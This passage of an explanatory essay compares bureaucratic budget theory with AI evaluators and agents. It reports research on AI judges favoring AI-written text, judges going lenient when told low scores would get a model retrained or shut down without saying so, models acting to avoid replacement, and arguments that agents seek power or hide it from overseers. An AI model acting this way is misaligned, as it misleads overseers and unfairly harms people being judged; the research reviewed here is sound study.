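For *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed members of the US Senior Executive Service in 1996 and 1997 and compared their answers with the public's. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives were more supportive than the public of higher spending on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. While 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

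The executives did not favor their own agencies either. Those at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which another department handled, deserved an increase more than those programs did.

Dolan concluded that economists should revise the theory that officials inflate budgets for their own gain. But she warned that her comparison with the public might make officials look more frugal than they are. People who answer opinion polls tend to ask for more of everything, while senior executives know what the government already spends and what Congress is likely to approve. An official can also think the country spends enough on health and still want ten more people in their own office. The survey is therefore better evidence of officials'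 politics than of how they behave when they submit a budget.

An experiment in Pakistan found more signs of departmental loyalty. For *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,000 senior officials to choose their top two priorities from a list of nine and divide imaginary funds between them. Police officials tended to choose law and order. That could be self-interest, but people who care about crime may also be more likely to join the police, and years of police work may convince them that law and order matters.

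The experiment also varied how much a given sum could achieve for each priority. About 81 percent of the officials treated their two priorities as complementary. If money went less far in health than in education, they gave health a larger share to keep the two in balance, even though favoring education would have achieved more in total. Since the funds were imaginary and the budget was fixed, the results don't show whether these officials would have fought for a larger budget.

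### The verdict after twenty years

Niskanen's model predicts that when a public service becomes cheaper to produce, the bureau providing it can promise so much more output that its budget grows. Demand for public services should therefore look elastic, meaning that total spending rises as the price falls. McGuire's *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), one of the first direct tests of the model, compared this prediction with existing research and found no support for it. A related prediction about how bureaus hire staff also failed.

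Blais and Dion (1991) brought together supporters and critics of the model in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*. The editors accepted that bureaus usually ask for larger budgets, but thought the link between those budgets and officials' own welfare was much weaker. Requests alone are weak evidence for the model, because a bureau that expects the legislature to cut every request has a reason to ask for more than it wants, and a bureau facing higher prices needs more money to do the same work.

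Weimer calls the results mixed and says the question is hard to settle because anyone who tests the model must also assume something about how closely the sponsor supervises the bureau. If a bureau's budget stays small, its chief may not want a larger one, or the legislature may be supervising the bureau closely. Niskanen's revised model, in which officials also value slack, is even harder to test.

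By then Niskanen had moved further from his original assumption that officials try to maximize their total budget. In the 1991 volume he recommended assuming that they maximize their discretionary budget instead. In a reassessment published in 1996, he called the framework of his 1971 book clearly incomplete. He was also proud of its practical influence, and noted that work in this tradition had inspired American states and cities, and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, to experiment with privatizing public services.

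### Officials who would rather manage less

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy accepted that officials are self-interested but denied that this leads them to seek large budgets. In his "bureau-shaping" model, senior officials have to do the work of arguing for a budget increase, but much of the benefit goes to junior staff, who get new posts and promotions, or to people outside the bureau.

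How much officials gain from a bigger budget also depends on which part of it grows. Suppose a pensions department costs 100 million pounds a year to run and pays out 10 billion in pensions. If the government raises pensions by a tenth, the department's budget grows by a billion pounds, but its officials may gain nothing. Dunleavy called the running costs the "core budget" and thought officials had much more reason to care about it than about money the department paid out to others.

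In his view, senior officials whose pay is secure care most about the kind of work they do. They prefer advising ministers in a small, expert team to supervising thousands of clerks who process claims. They can reshape the bureau to suit this preference by handing routine work to separate agencies, local governments or private contractors. They would then control less money and fewer people but have more interesting jobs. A bureau-shaping chief might therefore welcome a reform that a budget-maximizing chief would be expected to fight.

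Britain's Next Steps program, which began in 1988, was a reform of this kind. It moved work such as paying benefits from central departments to executive agencies with their own managers. By the early 2000s, more than three-quarters of British civil servants worked in 138 agencies or in bodies run similarly.

Oliver James, another political scientist, examined the reform in the Department of Social Security and then across the central government. He found that senior officials generally acted in ways that protected their position as the main policy advisers, much as Dunleavy had predicted. Agencies also did mostly routine work. James found that the idea that officials were simply pursuing the public interest fitted less well. It could not easily explain, for example, disputes between departments or changes that were little more than new names.

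But James also concluded that Dunleavy's original model gave officials too much freedom and politicians too small a role. Ministers wanted the reform, and a unit of officials working on efficiency for the prime minister promoted it. Staff in some specialist bodies, such as research establishments, wanted more independence from their departments. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed senior civil servants extensively for *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*. They also thought the model improved on theories of budget maximization but was still flawed.

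British officials might have accepted the reform because ministers insisted on it, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they wanted it. It is stronger evidence against the claim that all officials want larger budgets, because officials who wanted them should have resisted losing most of their staff. If Dunleavy was right, senior officials sometimes got what they wanted from privatization and contracting out, which politicians adopted partly to restrain self-interested officials.

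### Control of the proposal and of the facts

The studies of school finance support Niskanen's account of officials' power better than his account of their motives. In Oregon, officials got more money when they could confront voters with a worse alternative and when voters overlooked state aid. Officials don't have to be greedy to use either advantage. A superintendent who believes that children need smaller classes can threaten closure as effectively as one who wants a bigger office.

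Officials can also use their control of the proposal to change what the money buys. Biasi and colleagues used ballot text to classify the purposes of 7,511 school borrowing proposals in eight states. They estimate that voters tended to prefer more space, such as extra classrooms, while districts tended to prefer upgrades, such as athletic facilities. A district that puts both into one proposal can get its sports field approved by voters who wanted only the classrooms, which a test of budget size alone would not detect.

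This evidence is limited because the people making these proposals were not all career officials; school boards are usually elected. Officials in most government departments also probably have less power over their sponsors than Oregon's school officials had over voters, because a legislature, unlike a voter, can amend a budget, question the people who wrote it and punish them the following year.

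Still, officials want such different things that a legislature can seldom be sure its own officials share its aims. In the example, voters who know the budget will fall back to 90 if they reject a proposal will approve at most 110, whether the proposer wants a higher salary, a new sports field or better schools.

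## Whether AI evaluators favor AI

In imperial China, graduates of the civil service examinations went on to mark them. AI systems are moving into a similar position. Employers now screen job applicants with language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it, and many applicants use language models to write their applications. A government agency that used a language model to compare bids or grant proposals would often be using AI to judge work produced by AI.

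An AI evaluator might favor AI-written text over human-written text in general, which would help anyone with a good AI writing tool. It might also favor its own output over that of other models. This own-model preference would mainly help customers of the company that supplied the evaluator. Finally, the evaluator might favor AI as a subject, for example by recommending that people invest in it.

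### Human and AI descriptions of the same item

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for a general preference for AI-written text, using 109 products from an online store, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each product had a human-written sales listing, each paper an abstract and each film a plot summary. Five language models wrote rival descriptions, and the same five then chose between the human and AI versions. The instructions asked them to recommend a product, paper or film, without mentioning who had written the descriptions.

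For the products, the models wrote from a list of facts that OpenAI's GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing. For the papers, they read everything except the abstract. For the films, they got only the title and year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

A model that picks the AI version may simply be picking the better text. To check this, Laurito and colleagues also gave the choices to 13 research assistants, who did not know which version was which. They counted as bias only the amount by which the models chose AI text more often than people did. These are the percentages of choices that went to the AI version:

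| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for films when GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the text. Only six people judged each type of item, so the human figures are rough.

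The order of the two texts also mattered. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, picked whichever product came first 73 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which stops position from helping either side but pulls the result toward 50 percent. If position decides a share p of the pairs, and the model picks the AI text in a share t of the rest, the measured share is

p/2 + (1 − p)t.

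If position decides 40 percent of the pairs and the model picks AI text in 90 percent of the others, the measured share of AI picks is only 74 percent. Position effects therefore probably hid some favoritism in this experiment. If an office showed each pair to the evaluator only once, position could decide who won.

Other experiments have found similar preferences. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge strongly favored AI-written stories over human-written ones, though human evaluators found little difference in quality. AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) accepted 78 percent of AI-written research papers and 49 percent of human-written ones.

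In real peer review, however, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found no favoritism toward AI-assisted papers after accounting for paper quality. The study analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, using vocabulary to estimate which authors and reviewers had used AI. At one conference, AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference arose because AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers, whoever wrote them, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. These reviewers were people using AI, who may have corrected its preferences, so the result doesn't refute the experiments, but it shows that leniency toward weak papers can look like favoritism toward AI.

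### Whether models prefer their own writing

In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, the same five models wrote the text and made the choices, which produced a table of 25 writer-judge combinations for each type of item. In five of these combinations, a model judged its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the tables from 21,828 valid choices to see whether those five differed from the other 20.

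Let y be the share of choices in which chooser j picked writer i's text over the human version. Żatuchin's model is

y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·s + error.

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to all choosers, and bⱼ is how strongly chooser j leans toward AI text in general. s is 1 when the writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures own-model preference. In a complete table, γ is the average of the five own-model combinations minus the average of the other twenty.

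For products, those averages were 78.8 and 77.5 percent, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films, and the combined estimate was 1.9 points. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning the "self" labels to the choosers to see whether chance could explain this. Seventeen of them gave a combined difference at least as large (p = 0.14), so the test did not detect an own-model preference.

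The test failed to detect an own-model preference. It had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true preference of five points in the combined data, but it could easily have missed one of two or three. It was much weaker for films alone, where the estimate was highest. Any own-model effect is small compared with the preference for AI text that all the models share. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the result, but the underlying counts are public.

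An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave four models questions along with two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. Żatuchin applied the same method to its results and found an own-model preference of 14.8 points (p = 0.042, the lowest value possible with only four models).

However, the models also favored passages by other models from the same company, so part of the effect may come from similarities between related models. The task also differed from the one in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, where both descriptions covered the same item and there was no right answer to repeat. Suppose a model wrongly gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. If it writes a passage about the bridge, the passage will probably say 1932. When the model later chooses between that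 passage and a correct one, it could pick its own because it is repeating the error, not because it favors its own writing.

Żatuchin's review of other research suggests that models differ a lot in how much they favor their own output. In one study of 20 AI judges comparing texts of equal quality, eight favored their own output and nine marked it down. Another study found that when strong models preferred their own answers on tasks with checkable answers, the preference was usually justified because those answers were correct.

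### Résumés and cover letters

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use. Each opened with a short summary of the candidate. Several models wrote new summaries from the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, and was told to pick the stronger presentation of the candidate.

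Xu and colleagues report a "self-preference bias" of 67 to 82 percent for the larger models, after adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing. The bias is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human-written one. A bias of 82 percent therefore means the model would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. The models also tended to pick their own summaries when human judges preferred the human-written ones.

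"Self-preference" is a misleading name for this result, because a model that favored all AI writing equally would produce the same result. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, chose its own summaries more often than those of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. But GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, as did Llama 3.3 by a slight margin. This looks more like agreement about which model writes best than self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own text by 12 to 15.5 points after the adjustment for writing features, but when Xu and colleagues adjusted for human judgments of quality instead, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text.

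To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates in two versions, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluator, and the evaluator picked four of the ten. The AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect in practice could be quite different, because a real pool would not contain every candidate twice and an employer would normally read more than a summary.

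Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models that showed little preference for their own summaries, and used the majority vote.

| Evaluator | Original gap (points) | After the instruction | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
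| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Majority voting worked better, but a smaller gap doesn't prove that the panel chose better candidates, because a panel that picked at random would have no gap.

All five models in the study by Laurito and colleagues came out before 2025, and the hiring study used models of roughly the same generation. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10.

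The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Their preferences were strongest when they saw only the letter. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the most popular writer's average advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. The evaluators' preference for their own letters was small and varied by model. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, but the evaluators as a group also rated those letters 0.10 above average, so only about 0.12 points reflected a preference for its own writing. The same calculation gives about 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

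Even small differences can matter near a cutoff. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a small free model and weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the choice of writing tool. Roughly two more would have lost theirs anyway when the letters were added. Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their study can't show whether newer models still favor AI text over human text.

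### Favoring AI as a subject

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked eleven models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the five best options in investment, study, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in about 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it should appear, and asking what was best or most promising "right now" may have encouraged fashionable answers.

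Salaries provide a firmer benchmark. Trabelsi and colleagues matched AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs in American government records and asked the models to estimate the pay. They then swapped the two job titles and kept the occupation, place, industry and other details the same. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 percent, while the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was 2.7 percent. The models therefore exaggerated the AI premium by about

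1.102/1.027 − 1 ≈ 7.3 percent.

The swap changed the whole title, so the word "AI" may not account for all of the effect. But all eleven models overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for comparable jobs. They also overestimated graduate numbers by about 28 percent more for AI programs than for other computing programs. An agency that relied on such estimates to set pay or plan university places would unintentionally spend too much on AI.

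The effect could also reinforce itself if AI evaluators helped choose the people who decide how much to use AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI, without changing the candidates' qualifications. Seven models consistently marked down candidates who stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge of decisions, but did not consistently reward open enthusiasm for AI. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, preferred candidates who described using AI neutrally to those who praised it.

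Mao and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the members of company boards. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5 percent of proposals with a serious flaw, while skeptical boards approved 14.9 percent. Both kinds approved 97.5 percent of the sound proposals. The trusting boards were also more willing to hand decisions to AI. Mao and colleagues told the simulated members what attitude to take, so these results are weak evidence about real boards. The résumé results are stronger evidence, and they matter for government because an agency would want some staff who are good at checking AI's work.

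### Favoritism without an interest

An evaluator shows favoritism when it treats one group better than merit justifies. It acts from self-interest when it does so because it stands to gain. The graduates who became examiners in China could have shown favoritism with or without self-interest, since they had relatives to help and had spent years learning to admire a particular kind of essay.

In the experiments on writing and pay, the researchers neither offered nor described any benefit to the models from their choices, so familiarity is a simpler explanation than self-interest. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar material would tend to find the same kind of writing predictable. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges preferred machine-written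 summaries even when other models had written them, which also suggests a shared style. Pagan and colleagues could explain nearly all the differences between writers with measurable features, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. Enthusiasm about AI in the training text could explain the inflated salaries.

Labels can affect AI evaluators' preferences, as style can. Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Saraf and colleagues in which changing only the name of the supposed author shifted preferences by up to 50 percent. Claude and Gemini both favored text with Claude's name on it, and self-preference can't easily explain Gemini's choice. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small bias when only the filename changed.

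*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of loyalty between models. Three AI judges rated 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some versions, the instructions warned that low scores would lead to the model that wrote the answers being retrained or permanently shut down. The judges generally became more lenient. They also became more lenient when the instructions said that high scores would release the model to millions of users, which should have made a careful judge stricter. In that version, one judge flagged 23.3 percent of borderline answers as unsafe, down from 33.1 percent.

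Gupta and colleagues suggest that training had made the judges avoid conflict. That is plausible, but a judge that favored other models would also be lenient in both situations, since release presumably benefits the model. A better test would include a version in which a person's job depended on the score. If the judges were just as lenient toward the person, favoritism toward other AI systems would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers could search the written reasoning of only one judge, and none of its 4,560 judgments mentioned the consequences, so an auditor who read only the stated reasons would have missed the effect.

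Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a result counts as capture only if those who benefit worked for it. These experiments show repeated favoritism, but not that the evaluators worked for anything. They also can't rule out that a future system with its own goals would. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the models may be reacting to style rather than to who wrote the text, but points out that the harm to people is the same. A builder who writes her own bid can lose to a rival with a better writing tool even if the evaluator has nothing to gain.

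The cause of the preference affects what an agency can do about it. If the cause is style, the agency can have every bid rewritten in the same style before the evaluator sees it. Żatuchin cites a study in which this cut own-model preference by a third to a half. An evaluator acting from self-interest, however, might look for other signs of who wrote the bid. Buying evaluators from several companies would help reduce own-model preference, but not a bias that all of them share. The panels that Xu and colleagues tested worked because two of the three members had little of that bias to begin with.

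## What AI agents do with discretion and resources

An AI evaluator can favor AI-written text without gaining anything by it, but it only produces evaluations. Companies and governments also use AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them open files, run programs and use money or computing time. An agent has no salary to raise or sons to educate, so most of the motives of Chinese, Prussian and Japanese officials don't apply to it. It might still seek a larger budget if that helped it do its job.

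### The argument that any goal is a reason to seek resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. An AI agent pursues some goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or information.
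3. A capable agent does whatever best serves its goal, so it will tend to acquire these things, whatever the goal is.
4. The people who build the agent can't be sure, before they put it to work, that they have trained this tendency out of it.

Bostrom listed self-preservation alongside resources because an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goals. In some tests, models have taken steps to avoid being replaced, which fits this part of the argument.

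Niskanen had reasoned similarly about public-spirited bureau chiefs. An AI agent would be in their position, but without salary or prestige as motives. If the argument is right, an agent whose only goal was to clear a city's backlog of building permits would have a reason to seek more computing time than the city would choose to give it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, they defined the "power" of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a wide range of possible goals. They proved that in many kinds of environment, the best way to pursue a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to situations with more power. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a room with three exits and the other to a corridor with one.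 An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal should think each of the four exits equally likely to be its favorite, and therefore expect it to choose the first door three times out of four.

Training might not remove an agent's tendency to seek power. Seeking power often produces results that trainers reward, so *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing it could teach an agent to do it discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. Officials who value slack have a similar reason to hide it from their sponsor.

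### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is willing to accept that resources would be useful to an agent, but he denies that it will therefore tend to acquire them. Whether something is worth pursuing also depends on what it requires, how likely the attempt is to fail and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

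Dunleavy thought senior British officials made the same kind of calculation about bigger budgets.

Gallow also works out what an agent with random goals would do. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one involves gathering resources. In more complicated choices, it leans toward options that have more predictable results, keep its present goals intact, or leave it more choices later, as in the example with the doors. But he argues that keeping choices open is not the same as acquiring resources or power, although the two sometimes coincide.

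Gallow's objection is weakest when asking for resources takes little effort. If the permit agent can get more computing time by sending one message, it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Random goals also poorly describe an agent that a company has trained for a particular job. He mentions this problem but sets it aside because he is replying to people who assume that a future AI could have almost any goals.

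Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that Gallow rejects. He treats power as a matter of which results an agent can bring about and how likely it can make them. An agent that maximizes its expected success will choose to have extra resources, and will take some risk to get them, if they would make it more effective whatever its goal.

Real choices are seldom so simple, since taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict which ones an agent with unknown goals would choose. In a version of his example, an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one-half, leaving each of the others at one-sixth. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will take the first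 option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is one-half instead of one-third. The choice depends on the agent's goals, so ranking the two options by power would not predict it.

Tarsney's criticism is that the tendency to acquire resources is real but often predicts little. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive for almost any goal. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. An AI system that handles permits in one city office, with auditors and other departments around it, is much closer to the case with many rivals.

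*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) builds on Gallow's work and concludes that the argument needs more specific assumptions about what motivates AI agents and how they are built. Experiments can test some of those assumptions.

### Agents with no assigned task

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models the files of four imaginary public services, which divided a city budget among residents' proposals, staffed hospital wards, assembled a college course catalog and monitored waterways. Each set of files contained unfinished business that the office had the authority to settle, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the records. The models could read and write files, create folders, run simple programs or declare themselves finished. Three-quarters of the 2,400 runs began with an open instruction, such as "Do what you want." The rest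 began with a request for a short summary of the files.

Under the open instructions, agents read the records in 97 percent of runs, but they produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. They mostly kept reading, often returning to the same files, until they ran out of turns or time. When the instruction asked for a summary, they produced something in 86 percent of runs, but in half of the runs they never opened the records they were meant to summarize. Testing the limits of the system, or "boundary probing", made up only 0.7 percent of all turns, and most of it was reasoning about software the agent could not load.

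An idle agent gains no free time, so this record is weaker evidence of laziness than it would be for an official. Some of the idleness also came from the design of the experiment. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent noted that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

The experiment is also weak evidence about budget-seeking. The agent had no way to gain more money, staff or computing time, so it could not have shown an inclination to seek them.

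Most of the models were small or are now old. They included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models that can run on modest hardware. Kozachek and Srivastava later added 600 runs with the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." They replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available to them, with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished business in 87 percent of its runs, compared with 3 percent for the other nine models. In 35 percent of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, which none of the others did. Sonnet 4.5 ran through different software, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a gap this large suggests that weaker models are passive, not AI agents in general.

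One European university used the results to choose Mistral Small as its assistant for advising applicants, because none of the model's files contradicted the records or consisted of empty boilerplate. Mistral Small had produced something in only about 3 percent of its open-ended runs. This method selects for competence in a sense, but it favors caution, since a model that writes almost nothing has few chances to be wrong.

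### Whether agents waste what they have

An agent's nearest equivalent of slack is using more tokens than its work needs. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the token.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested how a fairly small open model repaired faulty computer programs under different budget rules. The limit in the main experiment was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each rule was tested in 544 runs.

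| Rule | Programs repaired (%) | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5 | 10,088 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5 | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced without telling the agent | 53.5 | 630 |
| Limit enforced, with an unrelated sentence added | 60.7 | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9 | 609 |

Enforcing the limit cut spending by 94 percent, but the agent also repaired fewer programs, so the extra tokens were not all slack. Each repair under the silent limit cost about 1,180 tokens. Each additional repair that the agent made without a limit cost

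(10,088 − 630)/(0.735 − 0.535) ≈ 47,000 tokens.

The agent used most of its tokens in the quarter of runs where it kept trying without success until it reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000. This resembles the overproduction in Niskanen's original model, where the last units cost far more than the earlier ones.

Telling the agent about the budget did little. When nothing enforced the limit, the agent used about six times the stated amount on average. When the limit was enforced, stating it worked no better than adding an unrelated sentence that described the task as part of a batch of evaluations. That sentence raised the repair rate by 7 points over saying nothing, so if Nabi and colleagues hadn't tested it, they might have credited the budget announcement with an improvement that didn't depend on mentioning the budget.

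The results look more like a failure to manage a budget than an attempt to enlarge one. An agent that valued slack might have spent more of its allowance when it knew how much it had, but spending under the enforced limit was almost the same whether or not the agent knew about the limit. However, a limit of two attempts leaves little to waste, and a larger model might keep better track of its budget.

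Larger models have trouble with budgets too. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. The researchers recorded each model at work, then replayed the record up to successive points and asked the model how much more it would need to finish, or whether the task had become impossible. In all four settings, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On tasks they eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

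These models underestimated costs, whereas Niskanen's bureau chief exaggerates them. The models' estimates did not affect what they received, so they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, unlike an official who understates a project's cost to get it approved, expecting that nobody will cancel it halfway. Overoptimism is a simpler explanation. It also wastes tokens, since stopping each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used on failures.

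### Whether agents would pad a request

No published experiment seems to have put an AI agent in the position of Niskanen's bureau chief, with an ordinary job, private knowledge of what the job costs, and a way to ask for more resources, though a few come close.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a system in which agents request budgets and a coordinator caps the requests to prevent over-claiming. The cap is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that agents claim too much. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), models had to divide a fixed budget among several problems. When the budget was tight, most of them failed mainly by spending it on the wrong problems. No model could enlarge the budget, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models would seek a larger one. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), agents competed for shares of a limited resource. Their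 assigned aim was to maximize their own gain, so the experiment can't show whether agents with a different job would compete for resources unprompted.

An experiment on advice suggests how AI agents might pad their requests. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models knew a number that the recipient of their advice did not, and each was assigned an interest in having the recipient act on a different number. Left to themselves, the models reported the true number plus exactly the amount of their bias. An agent with a bias of 5 would therefore ask for 25 for a job that costs 20, and 35 for a job that costs 30. A sponsor that knows about the bias can subtract 5 each time to recover the true cost, which removes the agent's information advantage, but a sponsor that doesn't know overpays by 5. The models may have been so predictable because vagueness would not have helped them in this game,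 and *Truthful AI Advisors* acknowledges that they might behave differently where it would.

Researchers could test the resource-seeking argument directly by letting agents request a budget for tasks when the researchers already know how much each task needs. They would vary whether the sponsor can check that amount and whether the agent can use any surplus to pursue its goal further. If agents asked for more only when the surplus was useful and nobody could check, that would support the argument. If they padded every request by the same amount, they might just be allowing for mistakes.

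### When nobody is responsible

A team of agents can serve the public badly even if none of them is after anything. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. In one task they had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would have cost at least

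(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

Teams generally caught fewer cases than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two versions of Claude Opus, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote its own part, and often no agent ran the finished program on real patient records. When an agent on a team noticed that the program was missing cases, it was less likely than an agent working alone to try to fix the problem. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program,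 noticed the harm and tried to fix it. They didn't assign these behaviors at random, so the adjustment doesn't prove that differences in the behaviors caused the gap.

In a second task, agents built a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, by about 12 points on average, but the same three behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the difference. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

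The sepsis result resembles Weber's complaint about conscientious officials in Germany after Bismarck. The programmers had no careers to protect, and the researchers gave them no conflicting goals. So a government that got bad results from a team of AI agents could not conclude that the agents had been serving themselves.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than in ordinary teams.

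All the models came from Anthropic. The study uses the single agent's decision as the standard, although the teams' programs also cost less to run. A hospital might not want either extreme, but it would presumably want someone to test the program before deciding.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can do harm. But the restraint that would keep an agent from seeking resources nobody gave it can also keep it from repairing a fault in another agent's work. Appointing a safety lead avoids some of this conflict, because that agent's instructions include checking the whole system.

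## Albania's AI minister and the control of AI officials

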